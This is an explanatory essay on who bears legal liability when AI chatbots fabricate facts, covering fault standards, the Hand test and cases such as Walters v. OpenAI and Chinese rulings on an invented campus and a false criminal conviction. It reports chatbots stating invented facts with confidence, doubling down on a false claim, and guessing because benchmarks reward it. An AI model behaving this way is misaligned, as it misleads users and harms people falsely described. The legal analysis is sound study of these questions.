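# Fault Standards for Harm from Unverified AI Output: Users, Deployers and Developers

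## Fabricated output, the parties involved and the three fault standards

Fabricated output is false content that an AI model produces and presents as fact, such as an invented court ruling or quotation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI research tools, write it as fluently as they write true statements, so readers usually cannot tell the two apart without checking. The legal question is who should pay when readers who do not check lose money or their health, or when the false content harms someone else whom it describes.

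Courts and legislatures can choose among three broad fault standards. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they were careless. Under an intent-based standard, they pay only if they meant to do harm, knew that a statement was false, or recklessly disregarded the danger. A legal system can hold the company that trained a model to one standard and the professional who relied on its answer to another.

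### What the term covers

The vocabulary for fabricated output is unsettled. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the word to confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. A footnote records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software. Some engineers use "confabulation" more narrowly. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, it means an arbitrary answer that tends to change when someone repeats the question.

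The wide meaning is more useful for liability, because a client who missed a deadline suffers the same harm whether or not a second query would have produced a different wrong date. Calling output "fabricated" also does not mean that anyone intended it to be false. A model can produce a false citation without any person wanting it to, and fault standards concern the states of mind and conduct of people and companies.

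### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the developer fits the model to the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. The model reproduces spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. The paper proves that the error rate in generating valid statements is at least roughly twice the error rate in sorting statements into valid and invalid. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text was true. The appeal deadline of an obscure tribunal is plausibly a fact of this kind.

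This account explains invented citations less well. Authors and libraries mention published works many times, so by the same reasoning models should make few errors about them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that these errors occur instead because a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

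The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct such errors, and here the scoring of tests gets in the way. Suppose a model's best candidate answer has a probability *p* of being right. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Answering then earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a guess pays even at *p* = 0.05. If the test subtracts *L* points for a wrong answer, the average becomes *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of three points puts the threshold at 75%. (Damages would be a penalty of similar shape, charged to a company instead of a test score.)

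Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2026 and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that one gave little. They also had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. On the published scores, this reduced wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 28% to about 9%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who picks models by accuracy would therefore reject the version that gave fewer wrong answers.

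Human raters push models in the same direction. Developers commonly train models towards the answers that people prefer, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. A more pessimistic explanation comes from a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often models hallucinate, which matters more for liability than whether they can.

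Experiments on small models suggest that AI systems could avoid some fabrication by using information they already contain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared each of ten models' strongest internal score for beginning an answer with its strongest score for beginning an abstention. The gap between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, because the parts of the network that promote an answer act early, while those that oppose it act late and too weakly.

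Making a model abstain is easier than making it abstain at the right times. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested twelve versions of small open models with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. Adding one line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then had almost no effect. When forced to answer, the same models were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so abstaining on nearly every question loses many correct answers. The four larger models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at the two highest thresholds each would still have scored better by never answering.

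Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, gives some indication of how common fabrication is now. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong. When it does not answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers in part. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does not answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time. The wide gap between these leading models suggests that the rate depends heavily on choices developers make. The rate is a poor measure of knowledge, however, since a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

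Invented references are becoming rare in the newest models, according to a Stanford study that the Russian journalist Губайловский reported on in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, but many earlier ones remain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 non-existent ones entered the literature in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

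### One missed deadline and four parties

An adviser handling a client's dispute with a public agency needs to know how long the client has to appeal. The adviser asks an AI research assistant, which returns "60 days" and cites a regulation that does not exist. The true limit is 30 days. The adviser files on day 45, the tribunal rejects the appeal as late, and the client loses a claim worth $50,000. In this example, a timely appeal would have succeeded.

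Four parties are involved. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the legal-information company that built the research assistant on that model and sells access to the assistant. In other cases, one company is both developer and deployer. The adviser is the user, who prompts the system and acts on its output. The client is the injured party and may never have heard of either company.

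The adviser's mistake is easy to understand. NIST attributes much of the risk to the output's confident tone, and a tool's good record adds to it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated legal brief in which a run of sound analysis precedes the first false citation. A lawyer who spot-checks the opening paragraphs and finds them accurate may become less careful just before the first error.

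Two variants change who is hurt and how. In the first, a patient asks a health company's chatbot how much of a heart drug to take, gets an answer that is ten times the right dose, and ends up in hospital. The user and the injured party are now the same person, and the harm is bodily. The user could also be a doctor, with the patient as the injured party. In the second, someone asks a chatbot about a local building firm and gets an answer that the owner committed fraud, with a citation to a newspaper report that does not exist. The user posts the accusation online, customers leave, and the firm closes.

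The adviser and perhaps the patient had a chance to verify the output, but the builder did not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, holds that any general liability framework must accommodate this difference in control, and contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that their treatment involves AI.

### From intent to strict liability

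Each of the three standards covers a range on a longer scale. The table applies each step of the scale to the adviser because the adviser's state of mind is the easiest to picture. Courts can ask the same questions about a company by looking at the people who run it.

| Step | What the injured party must prove | What it would mean for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defendant acted in order to cause the harm | Wanted the client to miss the deadline |
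| Knowledge | The defendant knew that the statement was false, or that harm was practically certain | Had read the real rule and passed on "60 days" anyway |
| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Suspected that the citation was false and did not look |
| Negligence | A reasonable person in the same position would have taken more care | Trusted the answer when a competent adviser would have looked up the rule |
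| Strict liability | The defendant caused the harm; for a product, also that it was defective | Would pay even after a careful check, for instance if the official website showed the wrong limit |

The first three rows together make up the intent-based standard. Exact definitions differ between countries and areas of law. The last row is hypothetical for most advisers, because the law seldom holds them strictly liable for bad advice. US defamation law calls the second and third rows together "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, with or without spite.

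Recklessness is close to negligence, but it requires that the adviser saw the risk. An adviser who never thought about the risk can still be liable for negligence, because a reasonable adviser would have considered it. This makes negligence much easier to prove, since the client can point to what the adviser did and need not show what the adviser was thinking.

Knowledge is harder to assess when the defendant is a developer. A company that measures its model's error rate knows that some share of the answers will be false, but not that the adviser's answer about the deadline is one of them. Whether this general knowledge should be enough is a central dispute about intent-based standards. The internal signals that Nguyen and colleagues found do not settle it, because the company's staff did not know about the pattern of activity inside the network when the adviser typed the question.

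### The elements of a negligence claim

A claim in negligence has four elements, and the injured party must prove all of them.

The defendant must first have owed the injured party a duty of care. An adviser clearly owes one to a client. The developer, however, has never dealt with the client, and the client's loss is purely economic, meaning it does not result from personal injury or property damage. Courts are wary of imposing duties to prevent such losses between strangers. The patient who received the wrong dose could more easily establish a duty against the same kind of company, because the law protects people more readily from physical injury than from financial loss.

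The plaintiff must next show breach, meaning that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. The argument against the adviser is short because looking up one rule takes minutes and the claim was worth $50,000. For a developer, the court would have to ask which precautions were available when the developer released the model and what they would have cost.

Foreseeability matters because nobody has to guard against a danger that no reasonable person could have anticipated. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. They support this with a physics-style model in which output flips from sound to false at a calculable step. The model is drastically simplified to a single network component and four hand-picked types of content, so it is weak evidence about when a commercial system will fail. Their legal point does not depend on the model, because NIST described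 fabrication in 2024 as a natural result of how generative models work, and OpenAI publicly calls it a fundamental challenge for all large language models. These statements make it hard for a developer or a professional user to claim that fabrication was unforeseeable.

Causation involves a factual question and a legal one. The factual question is whether the loss would have happened anyway. If the client had already decided not to appeal, the wrong date did not cause the loss. The legal question is whether the loss is closely enough connected to the breach, and a developer would point out that the adviser's failure to check came between the output and the missed deadline. Herbosch disagrees with scholars who hold that the unpredictability of AI undermines causation altogether, and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide whether better treatment would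 have changed a patient's recovery.

The last element is damage. An adviser who discovers the error on day 29 and files that afternoon has been just as careless, but the client has lost nothing and so has no claim in negligence.

### Tort, contract and discipline

Negligence, defamation and much of product liability belong to tort, the body of law that compensates people for wrongs whether or not they had an agreement with the wrongdoer. An award is usually meant to put the injured party where they would have been without the wrong.

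Contract law enforces promises. The client has a contract with the adviser, the adviser has one with the deployer, and the deployer probably has one with the developer, but the client ordinarily cannot sue on the last two. A party can be liable for breaking a promise even if it was not careless, so a deployer that guaranteed correct deadlines would owe the adviser damages for a wrong one, however well it had built the tool. Few deployers would give that guarantee, and software terms often exclude or cap liability for wrong output. Advisers typically promise only reasonable care, so the client would still have to show that the adviser was negligent.

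Professional discipline, by contrast, is meant to punish misconduct or protect the public, so a regulator can reprimand or suspend the adviser even if the client lost nothing. Discipline also depends on the degree of fault. Restrepo and colleagues read the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers as treating the unknowing filing of a fabricated citation as a failure of competence and diligence. A lawyer who learns that the citation is false and still relies on it before the court breaks a separate rule against knowingly making false statements. Neither finding compensates the client, who must still bring a claim in tort or contract to recover the $50,000.

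## Negligence by developers: what counts as reasonable care

All current models fabricate some of their output, so a court judging whether a developer took reasonable care has to decide how much prevention is enough and which measures cost too much to require.

### The Hand test

The best-known formula comes from a 1947 US case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so in practice the comparison is between a precaution's burden and the expected loss it prevents.

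Suppose advisers ask an AI research assistant one million questions about appeal deadlines in a year. The model fabricates 1% of its answers, or 10,000 deadlines. Of these, 200 (2%) go uncaught and cost a client $50,000 each. The expected loss is $10 million, or $10 per question. The developer could add a program that checks every cited regulation against an official database. If this halves the losses, it saves $5 per question. If the check costs $3 per question, the Hand test requires it because it costs less than it saves. If it costs $6, a developer who omits it is not negligent under the test, even though 100 clients a year lose claims that the check would have saved.

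The result depends on how well the developer can target the check. If only one question in a hundred concerns a deadline and the developer cannot tell which, it must check all hundred to protect one client. This raises the cost per deadline question from $3 to $300, so the developer no longer has a duty to check unless the other 99 questions also carry risks worth preventing. The developers of a general chatbot and a specialised legal tool could therefore owe different precautions even if both products run the same model.

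Whether reasonable care requires the developer's check also depends on how carefully users verify answers. If advisers missed only 1% of the false deadlines, the check would save $2.50 per question, and the developer could reasonably skip it even if it cost only $3 per question.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for developers partly because it takes account of benefits to other people. A model that refuses more questions also gives fewer correct answers, and a court can count that loss as part of the burden of taking precautions. Ramakrishnan disagrees with most earlier scholarship on AI liability, which largely opposed negligence and preferred other rules.

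### Precautions and what they cost

Abstention is the precaution whose benefits and drawbacks are easiest to compare. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, abstaining whenever two answers disagreed lost Gemini 3 Pro ten right answers in every 100 questions and avoided about nineteen wrong ones. Ignoring the price of the extra query, abstaining is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. In the deadline example, a fabricated answer costs $1,000 on average and a right one saves the adviser a few minutes, so abstaining is clearly worthwhile. It might not be in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does little harm.

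The gap between leading models in Artificial Analysis' test suggests how much room developers have to reduce wrong answers. A plaintiff could cite Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers as evidence that a rival developer could have done better. The rival would reply that the comparison ignores the correct answers the more cautious model gives up, and that a test of recall shows little about a system that looks things up.

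The next precaution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. A University of Hong Kong ranking of 37 models gives some reason to expect this to help. In *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues found the models better at staying consistent with material they were given than at getting facts right from memory. GPT-5 came top, so the ranking covers models that newer ones have since overtaken.

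Retrieval can also introduce errors of its own. 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that an AI answer in a Chinese search engine wrongly stated, "according to the search results", that a lawyer had gone to prison for causing an explosion. Lawyers' names often appear in accounts of other people's convictions, so a developer could have anticipated such mix-ups and tested for them.

Testing by domain means measuring error rates separately for subjects such as deadlines, drug doses and criminal records, then spending the most where errors do the most damage. The legal news site 法治网, in *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), quotes Zhang Linghan, Fang Huiying and other Chinese scholars who recommend a similar approach. They would allow light review for entertainment news but require an authoritative database or several independent sources before a system states that someone broke the law. But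 a company that measures its error rate also produces evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

Correcting errors after complaints takes little effort because it deals only with errors that someone has already found. It suits false statements about a named person, which a system may repeat for months. It does little for the client with the wrong deadline, who learns of the error when the tribunal rejects the appeal. A correction can also be too broad. The lawyer in the explosion story believes that the search engine's AI now blocks his name, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026). Such a block would also suppress true statements about him, and possibly about other people with the same name.

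Warnings cost least of all, and they have played a large part in the few rulings so far.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided on 19 May 2025, is the leading American ruling on the care a developer must take. Mark Walters hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. Walters was a media spokesperson for the foundation, and Riehl was on its board.

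According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.*, Riehl then pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. When he supplied a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open it. After Riehl tried several more times, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit was about the attorney general's alleged harassment of the foundation. Riehl, who had a copy of the complaint, established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it.

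Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case. OpenAI then asked for judgment without a trial in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). Judge Tracie Cason granted the motion on three grounds, any one of which would have ended the case.

One ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. ChatGPT's replies had included a notice that it could not open the link and a knowledge cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. OpenAI had displayed several warnings about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction.

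Walters also lost because he did not show that OpenAI was at fault. A publisher in Georgia is negligent if it falls short of what a reasonable publisher with normal professional skill would do in the same position. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output, and Cason accepted this. She also counted OpenAI's warnings to users as part of its care. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he did not.

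The remaining ground was that Walters had suffered no harm, which he admitted in his deposition. He sought no compensation for actual loss, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports an argument by Walters's lawyer that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about others. Cason's reply is the most important passage for other developers. She said that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. If it were, OpenAI would be liable for every false output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability. The Hand test supports her, because knowing that a risk exists shows only that *P* is above zero. To show that the release itself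 was negligent, Walters would have had to show that the expected harm from ChatGPT outweighed the value of having it at all.

ChatGPT responded that it could not read the document, but a few attempts later it produced a summary of it. A narrower claim, that OpenAI should have made the model stop after the first of these responses, would have been harder to defeat, and a plaintiff could have called an expert to estimate the cost of that change. Walters called nobody to rebut OpenAI's expert, so the finding of reasonable care rests on one side's evidence. It also comes from a single trial court, whose ruling does not bind other courts. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and thinks it offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable.

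Goldman also doubts that industry practice is a good measure of care, since a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard and will nearly always meet it, while smaller rivals may not. US law addressed this problem in 1932, when Hand's court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most of the trade had none either. On that reasoning, leading the industry is good evidence of care but not conclusive.

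Ramakrishnan would ease the burden of proof that Walters failed to meet. If a model's behavior resembles a person's crime or intentional wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Product liability law already has such a rule, the "malfunction doctrine". It works well for products like brakes because a properly made brake hardly ever fails, so a failure is evidence of a mistake. But a carefully built model that answers a million questions will still fabricate some answers, so a single false answer is much weaker evidence that its developer was careless. Stronger evidence would be an unusually high rate of fabrication on questions of the same kind.

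### The invented campus in Hangzhou

A Chinese court reached a similar result through different reasoning. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it generated further answers saying the campus existed, and a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. The output acknowledged the error only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's own website. It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, where he claimed 9,999 yuan and lost.

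The dismissal must date from December 2025, as CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) says, rather than January 2026, the date given by Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect, which happens in China only after the time for an appeal has run out. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, also say the court published the case that day.

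The court disposed of the promise quickly. A chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make binding statements, and the company had not used it to make offers on its behalf. The larger question was which fault standard applied. Chinese law holds producers strictly liable for defective products, so the answer turned on whether the chatbot counted as a product. The court classed it as a service and gave four reasons for requiring fault:

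- A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and no workable quality standard exists to inspect it against.
- Its answers are not normally highly dangerous in themselves.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Applying the Hand test requires only the rate of false answers, which a provider can measure, so the inability to foresee a particular false answer matters less than it seems to. Insurers likewise price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. The lack of a quality standard is a more serious obstacle, since a product is defective only if it performs worse than it should, and nobody has settled how well a chatbot that answers questions on any subject should perform.

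Having chosen a fault standard, the court looked for a breach of duty, because the harm alone could not show that the company had acted wrongfully. Liang's claimed losses were a lost chance to apply and the cost of checking and suing, which are pure economic loss. The court set out three duties. Providers must strictly review output for content that the law prohibits. They must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and add a specific warning at the right moment when a question involves safety or other major interests. They must also use the technical measures common in their industry to make answers more accurate.

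The strictest duty concerns illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua University law professor also quoted in 浙江法治报, reads it as a duty to achieve a result, so the provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. For accuracy, the provider need only make a reasonable effort. The court thought current technology could not check every answer a general chatbot gives.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval to improve accuracy. The court found no fault. It also found no proof of loss and no sign that the invented campus had influenced where Liang applied. As in Georgia, the plaintiff would have lost even if the company had been careless.

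According to CTILS, the court expected reliability to reach the market average, with stricter measures in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. An average is easier to apply than the Hand test because the judge does not have to estimate losses. But under that standard, no provider is at fault for omitting a cheap and effective check if none of them has adopted it. Xiao Wan, a senior judge at the Hangzhou court, argues in 浙江法治报 that fault-based liability allows the standard to keep evolving. That is plausible if judges consider prices as well as industry practice, since a source check that costs $6 per question one year may cost $3 the next.

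### The invented conviction in Nanjing

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026), an analysis for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compares the Hangzhou case and *Walters* with a German case and a second Chinese case. The second Chinese case is almost certainly the suit against the search company Baidu by Li Xiaoliang, the lawyer in the explosion story. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an article in China's national court newspaper, 人民法院报, describes the Hangzhou ruling and an invented-crime case as the two cases that attracted wide attention.

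On 25 September 2024 Li, a Nanjing lawyer, searched for his own name. Baidu's suggested searches linked it to a criminal sentence, and its AI answers then included the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. He sent Baidu a formal letter and complained repeatedly through its hotline and a government hotline, but the claim never fully disappeared. In court, Baidu argued that fabricated output was an unforeseeable accident of an early technology, and that blaming the company would be too harsh on innovators.

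Courts at two levels rejected this. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reasoned that Baidu had actively processed the information and displayed it to the public, so it owed a higher duty to review it than a passive host would. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as stopping short of strict liability. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, compensation for distress, and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months. He received only a written apology, because the technology was young and Baidu had taken some corrective steps.

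The two Chinese rulings had different outcomes, but they are fairly easy to reconcile. Liang could not prove any loss, and the wrong answer he received was about a campus. The wrong answer about Li accused him of a serious crime, appeared in a public search engine, and remained there after he complained. Checking only statements that a named person has a criminal record would be far less burdensome than checking everything, and would prevent much more serious harm per answer. The Hand test would separate the cases in the same way, although neither court did the calculation.

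In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance to lower courts confirming that fault is the default standard wherever no statute provides otherwise. Under the guidance, judges should weigh the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the size and reach of the risk, and what developers and providers did and could technically have done to prevent harm. These factors are close to the terms of the Hand test but are not quantified. Sun Haoliang, in *规则转译* (2026), explains that medical and financial uses raise the level of care required but do not make liability strict.

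The guidance also imposes a separate duty to correct content after complaints. If generated content damages someone's reputation or privacy and the provider fails to stop it promptly after receiving a notice with initial evidence, the provider is liable for the harm. Li's letter to Baidu might have been enough under that rule. 人民法院报 adds that courts may hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious infringement.

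### General-purpose developers in English law

OpenAI and the company in Hangzhou trained the models behind their own chatbots, and Baidu ran the AI answers in its own search engine. In these cases, the courts did not decide what a developer owes when a different company builds the service, as in the case of the adviser. The most detailed view on that question comes from England, but it is not a court ruling.

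The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology business. It formed a subcommittee on AI in December 2024, held a public consultation in early 2026, and published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* that July. Specialist barristers wrote the statement to explain how existing private law applies to unintended harm. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has praised this one. The statement's conclusion that English law needs no new liability regime also suits the UKJT's purpose of promoting English law.

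Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the drafting, says in his summary of the position, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that a company that builds a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for careless work. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that a general model has so many different uses that an injured party may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

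This protects developers less than it appears to. Legal and medical questions are among the most obvious uses of a general model, and a developer that advertises its model's scores on law or medicine could hardly call them unforeseeable. The phrase "insufficiently tested" gives developers more protection. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, on the draft statement, takes it to refer to testing by companies further down the supply chain. If so, when a hospital chatbot that its deployer never tested gives the wrong dose, the deployer could be liable and the developer not. That makes sense where the deployer can test more cheaply because it knows which questions patients ask, but less sense where the fault lies in the model and only the developer can repair it.

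The adviser's client would probably lose a negligence claim against the developer before the court asked whether the developer had been careful. For purely economic loss, English law generally requires a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other, as Bristows also notes, and the client has no such relationship with the developer. The UKJT's position changed little between the draft and the final version, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026). In the United States, Ramakrishnan would widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury, but only when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. An invented regulation is arguably similar to a forged document, while a wrong number of days looks more like an ordinary mistake.

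One detail of the statement could discourage developers from taking care. A&O Shearman reports that a company is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already released software updates to address risks of harm. A cautious lawyer might then advise a developer to fix fewer risks, or at least to fix them quietly. Courts could avoid this by treating the updates as evidence both that the duty existed and that the developer met it.

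Under the statement, a system's autonomy is also relevant to its developer's liability, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That will matter more for an AI agent that files the appeal itself than for one that supplies a date to an adviser.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI and the company in Hangzhou both won partly because they had warned their users, but a warning may not always be enough to meet a developer's duty. The argument that it is enough is that a warning costs almost nothing and reaches everyone who opens the chat window, and an adviser who heeds it can look up one regulation in minutes. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind can no longer succeed.

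Neither court went that far. Cason also relied on evidence that OpenAI had tried to reduce errors, and on signals in Riehl's conversation, such as the statement that ChatGPT could not open the link. The Hangzhou court treated warnings and technical measures as separate duties, so a provider could satisfy one and still breach the other. In Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, Cheng likewise says platforms should warn clearly and keep improving accuracy.

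Under the Hand test, a warning does not replace other precautions. A warning costs so little that a developer should almost always give one, but the court must then ask which further measures are worth their cost given the losses that remain. In the deadline example, suppose that a warning prevents a quarter of the losses and leaves $7.5 million. The source check would then save $3.75 per question and cost $3, so the developer must still adopt it. The developer could leave the check out only if the warning prevented more than 40% of the losses.

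A standing notice that answers may be wrong is unlikely to stay effective for long. It appears beside both the 99% of deadlines that are right and the 1% that are false, so it doesn't help the adviser tell them apart. Each correct answer also gives the adviser a little more reason to ignore it. The Hangzhou court's requirement of a specific warning when a user asks a high-stakes question is an improvement, but the type of question triggers that warning, whether or not the answer is false.

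Warnings are weakest when the injured party is someone other than the user. The builder whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud never saw the notice, and it helps the builder only if the user who did see it checks the accusation before posting. Walters was lucky that Riehl checked. A more trusting journalist could have seen the same warnings and published the accusation, and Cason would then have found it much harder to conclude that no reasonable reader would have believed it. A Munich court rejected Google's argument based on warnings.

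A developer's marketing can also weaken its disclaimers. Dai and colleagues describe a Chinese case about an electric car whose automatic emergency braking fell short of the seller's advertising. The manual stated that the system only assisted the driver, but the court still held that the system failed to meet consumers' reasonable expectations of safety. This product liability case does not settle what negligence requires, but a company that sells a research assistant as a reliable source of law would face the same mismatch between its advertising and its disclaimers.

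A better warning would appear only on doubtful answers. The double query that Kalai and colleagues used to trigger abstention could trigger a warning instead. On their figures for Gemini 3 Pro, it would mark about 29 answers in every 100, of which roughly 19 would be wrong. The user would still see the ten correct answers that abstention would withhold. Because this takes only one extra query, a developer would find it hard to justify leaving it out of a tool for legal deadlines. But users might trust the unmarked answers more, and about nine of those would still be wrong.

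## Intent and knowledge: liability only for those who knew

A court decides whether a developer was negligent by comparing its conduct with what a careful developer would have done. Under an intent-based standard, the court must also find out what somebody was thinking. US defamation law requires this when the person defamed is a public figure, and English law requires it in any claim for deceit. Developers have a strong argument that they are not liable under either claim, because nobody was thinking about the false answer when the model produced it.

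### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Courts often treat people who knew that harm was practically certain as having intended it. Knowledge of falsity concerns the statement, not its effects, so an adviser who gives a client a deadline they know is wrong meets this standard even if they hope the client will file early. Recklessness requires less than knowledge. In US defamation law, a publisher is reckless if it actually had serious doubts about whether a statement was true and published it anyway.

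The US Supreme Court combined knowledge and recklessness into the actual malice test in 1964 to protect constitutional free speech. Public figures must meet the test with clear and convincing evidence, a higher bar than "more likely than not". Few defendants admit they had doubts, so plaintiffs usually rely on indirect evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) lists some of the evidence courts accept: the defendant made the story up, the story was wildly improbable, the defendant had a motive to harm the plaintiff, or the defendant suspected an error and would not acknowledge it.

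### Why the standard rarely reaches developers

The argument for developers starts from the fact that the law does not recognise a model as having a mind, so the guilty state of mind has to belong to a human being. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. Yet no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so none can know that it is false or doubt it. When the chatbot accuses the builder of fraud, the developer's staff have never heard of the builder. If a newspaper had printed the same accusation, the plaintiff could question a reporter and an editor about what they knew.

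Few lawyers dispute that models lack minds in the legal sense. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2023) uses words such as "lie" and "hallucinate", but explains in a note that AI does not act consciously or with purpose. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think the law can find intent without a mind. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court could attribute that conduct to a developer, deployer or user, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, and the system would not become a legal person.

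This suits an agent that works towards a goal over many steps better than a chatbot that invents one citation. A court would still have to decide whether the model "knew" that the citation was false. The court might use internal signals like those that Nguyen and colleagues measured as evidence, but a developer that had to pay because of signals that none of its staff had seen would in effect be strictly liable.

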